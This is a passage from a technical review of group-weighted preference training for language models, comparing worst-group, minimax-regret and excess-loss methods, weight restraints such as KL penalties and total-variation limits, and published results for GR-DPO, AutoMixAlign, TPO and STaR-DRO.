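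The opposite approach is to leave the weights unchanged until a gap is clearly larger than its noise. If losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4, a gap of 0.05 between two groups equals two standard errors only when each group has 512 pairs. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, collecting 512 fresh pairs by proportional sampling takes about 10,000 draws, and a group that really is worse off gets no extra weight until then.

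## Groups that stay worst whatever the weighting

Even with exact scores, a group can stay worst for a whole training run because extra weight does little to lower its loss. An adaptive method adds weight anyway, since it responds to the size of the loss, whether or not the loss can fall. This problem has four common causes, and extra weight affects each differently.

| Why the group does badly | What more weight does | What else could help |
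|---|---|---|
| Its labels disagree or contain errors | Nothing, once its loss is at the floor | Better labels, or splitting the group |
| Its task is harder for this model | Helps if the task is slow to learn, but not if it is beyond the model | Longer training or a larger model |
| Its preferences conflict with another group's | Lowers its loss and raises the other group's | Naming the group in the prompt |
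| Its data are too few | Helps until the model has memorised its examples | More data, or related data from other groups |

Training a model on the group alone helps tell these causes apart. If that model does well on held-out pairs and the shared model doesn't, either training has neglected the group or the group conflicts with others. If the group's own model fits its training pairs but fails on held-out ones, the group probably has too little data, although memorising wrong labels can produce a similar pattern. If it does badly on both, the task may be hard, in which case a larger model may help, or the labels may be inconsistent, in which case it won't.

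How strongly groups interfere also depends on how much of the model they share. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies linear tasks that share one layer. If the layer has at least as many outputs as there are tasks, all the tasks can reach their best solutions at once. With fewer outputs, the tasks may hurt each other, but a task with little data can also benefit from related ones.

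### Loss floors

Suppose a share $a$ of a group's labels on a pair favour the first response. If the policy's implied probability for that response is $p$, the group's expected loss is $-a \log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = a$, so the loss floor is

$$-a \log a - (1-a)\log(1-a).$$

A group whose labels agree 60% of the time has a loss floor of 0.673, and a group whose labels agree 95% of the time has a floor of 0.199. Both groups start at a loss of 0.693, so training can lower the first group's loss by only 0.02 and the second's by 0.49.

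If the prompt names the group, one policy can bring both groups to their lowest possible losses. Those losses still differ by 0.474, so the log-ratio of the weights keeps growing by 0.474 times the step size at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and equal starting weights, the divided group has 91% of the weight after 50 steps and 99% after 100, although no policy could lower its loss further.

This does little harm while the other group stays at its floor, where its average gradient is zero. It matters when the groups share parameters. In the extreme case, there is a single prompt that doesn't name the group, and the two groups prefer the same response 60% and 95% of the time. With equal weights, the policy settles at $p = 0.775$, with losses of 0.750 for the divided group and 0.317 for the united one. As the weight moves to the divided group, $p$ falls to 0.6. The divided group's loss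 falls by 0.077 to its floor of 0.673, while the united group's loss rises by 0.214 to 0.531. The weight never moves back because the united group's loss is still the lower of the two.

If the united group leans toward the other response instead, its loss rises until both groups' losses are 0.693, the same as before training. These outcomes are the correct solutions of the worst-group objective, so a smaller step size or a less noisy score would only delay them.

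The squared IPO loss also has floors. With the country survey's target margin of 50, the loss starts at 2,500, and the same two agreement rates give floors of 2,400 and 475. Even at the survey's tiny step size, that gap would raise the weight of the group with the higher floor from half to about 98% in 4,000 steps.

Extra weight on badly labelled data can hurt the group it is meant to help. Wu and colleagues consider two tasks with the same inputs and the same true parameters, but only the second has noisy labels. A linear model fitted to both has an error proportional to the second task's weight. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the error 1.8 times as large for both tasks. It is best to put more weight on the clean task, but a worst-group rule does the opposite.

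### Minimax regret optimization

The natural remedy is to subtract the floor before comparing groups. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \Big\},$$

which replaces each group's loss with its excess over the best that any model in the same family could do for that group.

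Their example has two groups and a model that must predict the same number for both, either 0.3 or 0.6. Loss is measured by squared error. One group's value is always 0.1. The other's is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so no prediction can bring its average loss below 0.25.

| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
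| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group objective picks 0.6, which saves the random group 0.03 and costs the constant group 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret arguably makes the worse choice. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model is far better for the second group and almost as good for the first. But a third model has zero loss on the first group and a loss of 1 on the second, so the first group's floor is zero. The worst excess losses of the first two models are then 0.5 and just over 0.5, and minimax regret picks the first. Without the third model, which is useless as a compromise, it would pick the second. They suggest this could happen in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

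Their algorithm applies multiplicative weights to the excess losses and retrains the model to completion after every weight update. They suggest up to $n^2$ updates for $n$ examples, which would mean a million training runs for 1,000 examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid the repeated retraining by training one extra model per group alongside the shared model. At each step, their method draws one example from every group and estimates that group's excess loss as the shared model's loss on the example minus the loss of the group's own model.

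While the group's own model is still learning, its loss is above the floor, so the estimate is too low on average. A group whose own model learns slowly therefore looks better served than it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that for convex losses this bias shrinks fast enough to keep the usual convergence rate of about $\sqrt{(\log K)/t}$ after $t$ steps, up to further logarithmic factors. With five countries, however, the method would train six language models at once.

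### Estimating excess loss from gradients

ExcessMTL, the method by He and colleagues whose convergence rates came up earlier, needs no extra models. It starts from a standard decomposition of a group's expected loss:

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{L(\theta) - L(\theta^*_{\Theta})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*_{\Theta}) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*)}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

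Here $\theta^*_{\Theta}$ is the best model of the chosen type and $\theta^*$ is the best model of any type. Better training can remove the estimation error. The approximation error comes from the limits of the chosen model type, and the Bayes error is the loss that remains even for the best model of any type. He et al. define excess loss as the estimation error plus the approximation error, whereas minimax regret counts only the estimation error. A task that the model type cannot fit well therefore keeps attracting weight under excess loss but not under minimax regret.

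To estimate the excess, ExcessMTL treats the loss as a quadratic bowl around the group's nearest optimum. If $d$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the optimum is a step of $-H^{-1}d$ away, and reaching it would lower the loss by $\tfrac12 d^\top H^{-1} d$. A language model has far too many parameters to compute $H$, so the method drops the factor of one half and builds a substitute from past gradients:

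$$\hat{E}^{\,t} = \sum_j \frac{(d_j^{\,t})^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{s \le t} (d_j^{\,s})^2}},$$

where $d_j^{\,t}$ is the gradient for parameter $j$ at step $t$. The method then divides each group's estimate by its average over the first three passes through the data, to put groups with different kinds of loss on one scale.

This estimate comes closest to the estimation error because it compares the model with a nearby optimum of the same network. When labels are noisy, however, gradients on single batches are not zero at a group's optimum, even though their average is. If these batch gradients stay the same size, the estimate falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and its running total, which sets the log of the weight, grows as $\sqrt{t}$. The weight can therefore still drift toward the noisier group, though much more slowly than when the raw loss gap accumulates.

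He and colleagues tested ExcessMTL by corrupting the labels of some tasks. In one test, a network had to recognise two handwritten digits in the same image, with noise in the labels for the second digit. At 80% noise, group DRO quickly put most of the weight on the noisy digit, and accuracy on the clean digit fell. ExcessMTL put most of the weight on the clean digit and kept its accuracy close to that of a network trained on that digit alone.

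Another test used Office-Home, a set of 15,500 images in 65 classes, divided into four tasks by image style. When the labels on one task were purely random, ExcessMTL lost the least accuracy, while every other adaptive method failed on the three clean tasks. Equal fixed weights did nearly as well as ExcessMTL on the digits and did well on a robot-arm task with noise in two of seven outputs, but most of the adaptive methods beat them on Office-Home.

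Clean validation data didn't solve the problem either. He et al. set aside a clean 20% of the Office-Home training data for a rival method, which used it to choose the weights. At high noise levels, this method did only slightly better than the version without clean data. Clean data can be used to detect that the model still does badly on the noisy task, but the extra weight then goes to that task's corrupted training labels.

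These tests used image and robotics models that have separate output layers for each task, and those layers can absorb some of the noise. In preference training, all groups normally share the same output. The larger networks also needed a penalty on large parameters to keep them from memorising the random labels.

### AutoMixAlign and its specialist models

AutoMixAlign estimates the achievable loss directly. Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model with DPO on each task alone and record its loss on every pair. They then train the shared model, or generalist, on the objective

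$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{z \in g} \max\big\{ \ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_g, z),\; 0 \big\},$$

where $\ell(\theta, z)$ is the loss on pair $z$ and $\theta_g$ is the specialist for task $g$. Once the generalist does as well as the specialist on a pair, that pair no longer affects the policy or the weights.

Each pair's excess loss is clipped at zero before averaging, so good results on one pair can't make up for bad results on another. If the generalist's loss is 0.2 above the specialist's on one pair and 0.2 below on the next, the average excess is zero but the clipped average is 0.1. Corrado and colleagues chose to clip each pair because clipping the task's average would bias gradients computed from small batches.

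The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three preference datasets, for chat, coding and harmlessness. IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check, MBPP and HumanEval test programming, and ToxiGen measures the share of non-toxic responses. The second row gives the highest score among the three specialists on each benchmark.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | ToxiGen | Average |
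|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| Best specialist | 43.4 | 16.1 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 53.8 |
| All data pooled | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Equal share per task | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

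The model trained with equal shares has the lowest average of the trained models because its coding score fell well below its level before training. Corrado and colleagues attribute a milder version of this decline to overfitting. When they removed the clipping from the policy updates, the generalist had a lower loss than the coding specialist within half a pass through the data, and its MBPP score fell to 48.6.

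Further runs with resampling separate the effect of clipping from that of adaptive weights. (Without clipping, the policy trains on the ordinary DPO loss, because the specialist's loss is a constant and has no gradient.)

| Average score | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Either change alone recovers most of the gain. Once the loss is clipped, adaptive weights add only 1.1 points in the resampling version and 1.8 in the reweighting version. Some of that may be noise, because the two versions are nearly the same algorithm when the weights are equal, yet their averages still differed by 0.6 points and their AlpacaEval scores by 4.2.

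On chat and coding alone, AutoMixAlign averaged 41.8 with reweighting and 40.2 with resampling, compared with about 35 for both pooled data and equal shares. On helpfulness and harmlessness, equal shares scored 53.2, almost as high as AutoMixAlign's 53.5 and 53.8.

Resampling clearly outperforms reweighting when there are many small tasks and one large one. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 harmlessness pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting draws all 11 tasks equally often, so in one pass it used only about 1,136 of the harmlessness pairs, and at most 90% of the trained model's responses were non-toxic. Resampling soon drew more harmlessness data and reached almost 100%.

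### When the benchmark is wrong

The most obvious objection to specialists is the extra training. AutoMixAlign trains one specialist and the generalist on each pair, so it needs twice as many model updates as ordinary DPO, regardless of the number of tasks. The specialists can train in parallel, and Corrado and colleagues point out that practitioners already do many training runs to search for a good data mixture.

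A harder problem is that a specialist's loss may be lower than the achievable loss. A specialist trained for three passes can memorise some of its pairs, including mislabelled ones. The generalist then appears to have room for improvement on those pairs, and a small, noisy group can keep drawing weight for the same reason as before.

On held-out data, the error goes the other way. A specialist trained on 50 pairs might have a loss of 0.60 when a model that also learned from related groups could reach 0.45. If the generalist is at 0.58, its excess is negative and the group gets no extra weight, although its loss could fall by another 0.13. The three-task results suggest that a specialist's performance is not the best achievable. The generalist trained with reweighting beat the best specialist on IFEval, AlpacaEval and MBPP, presumably because training on each task helped with the others.

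Agarwal and Zhang's variant for unevenly sampled groups divides each excess loss by a measure of its uncertainty. With plenty of data overall, the divisor for a group with 5% of the data is about 4.4 times that for a group with 95%. This keeps an unreliable estimate from dominating the weights, but the small group must be much further from its benchmark to get the same emphasis.

Subtracting a floor can also hide poor performance on a group. Suppose 95% of a group's members prefer the first response, but the trainers recruited annotators who barely know the group, and their labels favor that response only 60% of the time. A policy at $p = 0.6$ is at the floor for these labels, so its excess loss is zero and the group looks perfectly served. Measured against the members' real preferences, the policy's loss is 0.531, while the lowest achievable loss is 0.199.

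Weighting by raw loss doesn't fix this, because more weight only makes the model fit the same bad labels more closely. But the group still scores worst, which may prompt someone to check the data. One check is to have pairs of group members label the same comparisons independently. Two members should choose the same response about 90% of the time if the group splits 95 to 5, and 52% of the time if it splits 60 to 40.

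Even a floor that correctly reflects members' choices depends on how the trainers drew the groups. A 60/40 split may come from two subgroups that each agree completely. If the prompt included the subgroup, the floor would be zero instead of 0.673.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Another reason a group at its floor may still be badly served is that comparisons show which response people prefer but little about how much they care. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume each user has a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with $\kappa$ times the utility in place of the reward, so a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. The benchmark is the average utility a group would get from its best fixed mixture of responses.

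One of their theorems, which extends a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, limits the share of this benchmark that any algorithm can guarantee when each user supplies one comparison and the prompt reveals nothing about the user's tastes. The limit is

$$\frac{4\,\big(\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12\big)}{\kappa},$$

which is 92% for $\kappa = 1$, 48% for $\kappa = 4$ and 20% for $\kappa = 10$.

The proof uses a group whose comparisons split 50/50 for every pair of responses. With $\kappa = 4$, suppose 17% of members give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 83% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. These preferences cancel exactly in the comparisons because the smaller group's preference is stronger. Always giving the special response would yield an average utility of 0.170, compared with 0.083 for any other response, but the special response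 can't be identified from the data.

The lowest possible loss on these labels is 0.693, which is also DPO's initial loss. The group's excess loss is therefore zero before training begins, even though a better policy could double its average utility. Reweighting the groups cannot help, because the labels contain no information to learn from.

The theorem applies to any group, including the worst-off one. It limits what an algorithm can guarantee, not what a policy can achieve, since someone who knew the utilities could choose the special response. Several comparisons from each user would also help, because the 17% would pick the special response almost every time. Brodkey and colleagues also show that if a group's members share a favourite response, their algorithm comes close to the full benchmark as data accumulate.

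Results with real preferences may be much better than the worst case. In a test based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated choices followed the ratings without noise, a case in which the theorem allows no guarantee. For the worst of six overlapping groups, the benchmark utility averaged 1.08 times what the policy delivered, compared with 1.28 times for a method that gave everyone the same mixture.

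### Equal loss or equal excess loss

Comparing raw losses also implies a different standard of fairness from comparing excess losses. The difference is clearest when groups prefer different responses. Suppose one policy serves a divided group, which prefers the first response by 60 to 40, and a united group, which prefers the second by 95 to 5.

| Rule | $p$ for the first response | Divided group's loss | United group's loss | Divided group's excess | United group's excess |
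|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Equal excess loss | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The case for equal loss is that a model's actual performance affects people, however hard their task is. Even if a perfect model would also do poorly on a group's task, the group's high loss is a reason to collect better data or use a larger model. Equal loss also needs no benchmark, which nobody can observe directly and a developer could set to its own advantage. In the example, equal excess leaves the divided group with a loss of 0.87, worse than before training.

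The argument for equal excess is that training should target the part of the loss it can change. Under equal loss, the united group gives up nearly everything it could have gained so that the divided group can come within 0.02 of its floor. If the groups are the same size, two thirds of all the people prefer the second response, yet the policy doesn't favor it. Brodkey and colleagues make a related criticism of GR-DPO, which is that controlling the largest group loss can still leave a group below that maximum far from its own best result.

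A defender of equal loss can answer part of this objection by minimising the second-highest loss once the highest can fall no further. That would protect a group whose loss could fall without raising the worst group's, but it changes nothing when lowering one group's loss raises the other's.

The choice between the rules then depends largely on why the divided group's labels split 60 to 40. If its members really disagree, a policy that leans toward the second response suits 40% of them, and the group has less at stake than the united one. If the split comes from careless labelling and 95% of the members prefer the first response, the two groups have opposite preferences of equal strength, and so equal claims. Accurate labels would then give a compromise of $p = 0.5$ under either rule. With the faulty labels, equal loss still gives 0.5, while equal excess gives 0.30.

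## Restrained and fixed weights compared with fully adaptive ones

Methods also differ in how far the weights can follow the scores. Some keep the weights fixed regardless of the scores. In fully adaptive methods, a group that keeps scoring worst ends up with nearly all the weight. Several methods fall in between, either setting hard limits on the weights or penalizing large shifts.

### Four ways to hold the weights back

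The simplest compromise mixes the average and worst-group objectives. Ramesh and colleagues describe it in an appendix, with a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and fixed weights $\mu_g$ for the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g \;=\; \max_{\alpha \in \Delta_K} \sum_g \big[(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g\big] L_g.$$

The right-hand side is the worst-group objective with a minimum share for every group. Group $g$'s weight stays between $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ and $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi$. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, that range is 10% to 60%. If $\mu_g$ is instead the group's share of the data, a group with 3% of the pairs is guaranteed only 1.5% of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

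A second option limits the distance from a base mixture $b$. In *TPO*, the base is the training mixture and the weights must satisfy

$$\tfrac12 \sum_g |w_g - b_g| \le \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the amount of weight that has moved between groups. With $\rho = 0.1$, at most a tenth of the total weight can move.

Fodeh and colleagues instead multiply each group's loss by a number between 1 and a ceiling $U$, so the trainer sets the maximum emphasis in advance. The fourth option has no hard limit but subtracts a penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, b)$ from the weight player's gain, so moving the weights further from the base $b$ requires a larger loss gap.

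The table shows each rule applied to the earlier example of one prompt and two opposed groups, with the 80/20 data shares as the base. Here $p$ is again the implied probability of the majority's answer.

| Rule | $p$ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the data shares | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Distance limit, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| KL penalty, $\tau = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
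| Multiplier ceiling, $U = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Blend, $\chi = 0.2$ | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Full worst-group | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each of the three hard limits gives exactly the worst-group solution once it is loose enough for the minority to get half the weight, which happens when $\chi$ is above 0.375, $\rho$ is above 0.3 or $U$ is above 4. The KL penalty only approaches that solution. Its odds for the majority's answer are $4^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$:1, which fall smoothly from 4:1 toward 1:1 as $\tau$ shrinks.

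A minimum share is more useful when one group sits near a high loss floor. In the earlier case, a divided group and a united group prefer the same response, by 60% and 95%, and the prompt doesn't identify the group. Full worst-group training ends with losses of 0.673 for the divided group and 0.531 for the united one. With equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, the divided group gets at most 75% of the weight. Its loss rises by 0.017 to 0.690, while the united group's loss falls by 0.117 to 0.414.

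### What a KL penalty does to the loop

Suppose the policy is fixed. Setting the derivative of $\sum_g w_g L_g - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,b)$ to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that the weights sum to one, gives

$$w_g = \frac{b_g \, e^{L_g/\tau}}{\sum_j b_j \, e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

The restrained weights therefore settle instead of shifting entirely to one group. For the two loss floors that differ by 0.474, plain multiplicative weights eventually put all the weight on the divided group. With restrained weights, an equal base and $\tau = 0.5$, that group's weight stops at 72%.

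The policy then trains on the value of the penalised problem, $\tau \log \sum_g b_g e^{L_g/\tau}$, which tends to the ordinary weighted average as $\tau$ grows and to the largest loss as $\tau$ shrinks. No term of the sum can exceed the total, so the policy that minimises this value has a worst-group loss at most $\tau \log(1/b_{\min})$ above the best possible, where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest base weight. When the base weights are equal, this is the $(\log K)/\eta$ bound from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, with $\tau = 1/\eta$. Because $\tau$ is in units of loss, $\tau = 1$ is a strong restraint on DPO losses near 0.7 and almost none on IPO losses near 2,500.

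In training, one can keep the usual penalty on leaving the previous weights and add the new one on leaving the base. With weight step $a$, solving the combined problem gives

$$w_g^{t+1} \;\propto\; \big(w_g^t \; b_g^{\,a\tau} \; e^{a L_g^t}\big)^{1/(1+a\tau)}.$$

For two groups and an equal base, the log-ratio $u$ of the weights becomes $(u + a \cdot \text{gap})/(1 + a\tau)$ at each step. This is the running total from before, except that the influence of old gaps fades. With $a = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and a steady gap of 0.14, the favoured group's weight levels off at 0.80. If the gap then reverses, the other group's weight overtakes it within about 70 steps, however long the first phase lasted. With plain multiplicative weights, this would take 300 steps after a 300-step first phase.

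The leak also damps oscillation. With the undamped losses $L_A = -\theta$ and $L_B = \theta$, a policy step of $b$ and small weights-to-policy swings, the smooth equations are $\dot\theta = bu/2$ and $\dot u = -2a\theta - a\tau u$, which combine to

$$s^2 + a\tau s + ab = 0.$$

Without the penalty, the middle term is missing and the swings never die out. With it, they shrink at a rate of $a\tau/2$ per step. For $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, updating the weights first as in GR-DPO, the swings fall by a factor of $e$ in about 41 steps, and doubling $\tau$ halves that time. If both players update simultaneously, the discrete steps tend to enlarge the swings, which then shrink only when $\tau$ is larger than $b$. With a very strong penalty, such as $\tau = 5$, there is no oscillation, but settling takes about 50 steps because the weights barely respond to the gap.

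How much the penalty raises the worst group's loss depends on the base weights. In this model the policy stops moving only when the two weights are equal. With an equal base, the policy therefore settles at the worst-group solution, $\theta = 0$, and the penalty adds no loss. With a base of 80/20 in favour of group A, the weights stay equal only if a loss gap persists to offset the base. The policy settles at $\theta = \tau \log 2$, or 0.069 for $\tau = 0.1$, which leaves group B's loss 0.069 above what the unpenalised game would reach. The penalty adds no loss for the worst group exactly when the base equals the equilibrium weights, and someone who knew those weights could often have fixed them from the start.

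Hard limits on the weights don't damp the oscillation by themselves. In the same undamped model, the blend with equal $\mu_g$ scales the force on the policy by $\chi$, so the characteristic equation becomes $s^2 + \chi ab = 0$. The oscillation slows but never dies out. At $\chi = 0.25$, its period doubles from 28 to 56 steps.

The limits also differ in how quickly the weights recover when the gap between groups reverses. If multiplicative weights update $\alpha$ in the blend, the log-ratio of $\alpha$ can keep growing long after the minimum share has stopped that growth from having much effect, and all of it has to be undone later. *TPO* projects the weights back into the permitted range after every update and starts the next update from there. With two equal groups, $\rho = 0.1$ and a gap that moves the log-ratio by 0.014 per step, the worse group's weight reaches its limit of 0.60 in 29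 steps. If the gap then reverses, the weight returns to 0.50 in another 29 steps, even after a thousand steps at the limit.

### *TPO*: a limit around the training mixture

*TPO* combines group weights with two other protections. It perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, and it allows for a share $\rho^S$ of flipped preference labels. The label protection has a closed form, which adds $\rho^S \max(m, 0)$ to the DPO loss at margin $m$. This term penalizes large margins, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$ (2.94 for $\rho^S = 0.05$) instead of at infinity.

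This label protection affects the group weights because the minimum loss depends on $\rho^S$. At the best margin, the loss is 0.199 for $\rho^S = 0.05$ and 0.500 for $\rho^S = 0.2$. The method permits a different $\rho^S$ for each group, so if a trainer marks one group's labels as less reliable, that group's minimum loss rises and it will get more weight however well the policy serves it.

The main test used short social-media texts. A model generated eight completions of each text from its first few tokens. A learned emotion scorer ranked them, mostly by how much fear they expressed, and this ranking determined the preferred and rejected responses. Clustering divided the data into six groups with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs, for test data with these shares and for test data with equal shares.

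| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, same shares | Qwen2.5-0.5B, equal shares | Llama-3.2-1B, same shares | Llama-3.2-1B, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| *TPO*, group weights only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| *TPO*, all three parts | 85.1% | 81.7% | 87.6% | 83.5% |

Adaptive group weights alone had little effect on worst-group accuracy. Across both models and all five test conditions, which included altered prompts and preferences, the change ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points, with an average gain of about 0.35. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On Qwen, most of the full method's gain came from perturbing the prompts, which alone raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 5.2 for all three parts together.

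That is weak evidence against adaptive weights in general, because the limits on the weights were tight. The search over $\rho$ went no higher than 0.2, but the equal-share test mixture is 0.32 away from the training mixture, so the weights could not reach it. The search also selected settings by average accuracy on validation data with the training shares, which gives little reason to prefer a wide limit. In a separate test on Llama, changing the group radius had only a mild effect.

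The limit does have a statistical benefit. One step in *TPO*'s proof bounds the error from limited data by the largest weighted average of the groups' errors that the weights can produce. If each group's error shrinks as one over the square root of its size, the bound for these six groups at $\rho = 0.2$ is 1.4 times the bound for weights fixed at the data shares. With no limit, it is 2.5 times that fixed-weight bound, because all the weight could go to the group with 3% of the data.

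### STaR-DRO: smoothed scores and bounded multipliers

The method by Fodeh and colleagues combines several restraints. It first divides the smoothed group losses, described in the section on noise, by the average loss of the groups in the current batch. The weight step then no longer depends on the scale of the loss, so the same step size doesn't have different effects for DPO and IPO. Losses of 0.02 and 0.01 also separate the weights as much as losses of 2 and 1 do.

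Next comes a replacement for the exponential update. With a parameter $\alpha$ slightly above 1, and the rescaled loss $\ell_g$ set to zero for any group missing from the batch,

$$q_g^{t+1} = \Big[\big(q_g^t\big)^{\alpha-1} + (\alpha-1)\,\eta\,\ell_g - \lambda\Big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the method chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights sum to one and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes ordinary multiplicative weights. Above 1, a group that stays easy can drop to a weight of exactly zero, which the exponential never allows.

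Suppose nine groups all appear at every step, and one has a rescaled loss 0.4 below the rest. At the largest published settings, $\alpha = 1.3$ and $\eta = 0.003$, that group's weight reaches zero after about 1,500 steps. Fodeh and colleagues reweighted for only about 845 steps, during the second and third of three passes over 1,268 sentences in batches of three. A rare group's weight can reach zero sooner because of the bias against groups missing from a batch.

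The last stage turns the weights into multipliers. For $G$ groups,

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right]_+^{\gamma}.$$

A group at or below an equal share of the weight has a multiplier of 1, and a group with all the weight has a multiplier of $U$. This is meant to emphasise hard groups without taking anything from easy ones, but the training loss divides by the sum of the multipliers, so the easy groups' share of the loss still falls. With nine equally common groups and $U = 20$, a group with all the weight supplies 71% of the loss, and each of the others drops from 11% to 3.6%.

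The multipliers can also be more extreme than the weights they are computed from. Fodeh and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.75$ and values of $U$ from 10 to 30. With $U = 20$, a weight of 0.30 becomes a multiplier of about 6.9, which gives the group 46% of the loss. A weight of 0.12, barely above the equal share of 0.11, becomes a multiplier of 1.6. The ceiling guarantees the other groups a minimum share of the loss, but below the ceiling this formula amplifies small differences between weights.

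On the clinical messages, STaR-DRO's average F1 score for labels was 1.08 points above plain fine-tuning's and 2.20 points above ordinary group DRO's, so ordinary group DRO did worst of the three. On validation loss, plain fine-tuning did worst. STaR-DRO's average group loss was 21.3% below plain fine-tuning's and 14.8% below ordinary group DRO's, which implies that ordinary group DRO's loss was roughly 8% below plain fine-tuning's. Ordinary group DRO's weights seem to have reduced the loss they responded to without improving the labels.

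Loss on individual groups fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. In one ablation, stronger regularisation lowered the loss of all nine groups without any change to the weighting rule, and narrowed the gap between best and worst by a third, from a range of 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. These results come from supervised training, where the model has correct answers to imitate, so they are better evidence about hard and rare labels than about groups of people who disagree.

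### GR-DPO against fixed weights

Ramesh and colleagues made the most direct comparison between adaptive and size-based weights. They trained a linear policy with four parameters on 300 synthetic preference comparisons from two groups. They varied the group sizes (equal or split 20/80) and how far apart the two responses in a pair tended to be, since closer responses are harder to tell apart. They repeated each case with three sets of features and 20 random seeds.

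| What differs between the groups | Adaptive compared with size-based weights |
|---|---|
| Size only | Slightly better or the same |
| Difficulty only | Lower worst-group loss (size-based weights change nothing here) |
| Size and difficulty | Lower worst-group loss, often by a wide margin |

When groups differ only in size, dividing by group size removes most of the problem. With one set of features, the adaptive version of IPO matched size-based weighting exactly. The adaptive version has an advantage when groups differ in difficulty, which can't be inferred from their sizes. But when groups differed in both size and difficulty, adaptive IPO could still choose worse responses despite a lower worst-group loss, as described earlier.

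Ramesh and colleagues say that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult. This follows from the update rule, because equal losses leave the weights at their starting values, so any change in them is noise.

The country survey experiment used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Before preference training, supervised training taught the model to give the most common answer. Over five seeds, adaptive IPO had a lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than plain IPO, and the gap between the best and worst countries narrowed.

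This comparison has no size-weighted baseline, but the group sizes suggest that one would have moved weight away from the two worst groups. These were the second and fifth, which are Egypt and Japan in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan has the most data of the five, and Egypt and Nigeria are nearly tied for second. Plain IPO therefore gives Egypt and Japan about 50% of the total weight, and size-based weighting, the obvious fixed correction, would cut that to 40%. The adaptive method increased their weights because it sets weights by loss instead of group size.

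Two other differences between the runs make the size of the benefit hard to judge. The adaptive runs used twice the learning rate of the plain ones, with each rate tuned separately. They also lowered the rate when the *worst* country's validation loss stopped improving, while the plain runs lowered it when the average loss stopped improving. Some of the gain could come from basing the learning-rate schedule on the worst group, which is also possible with fixed weights.

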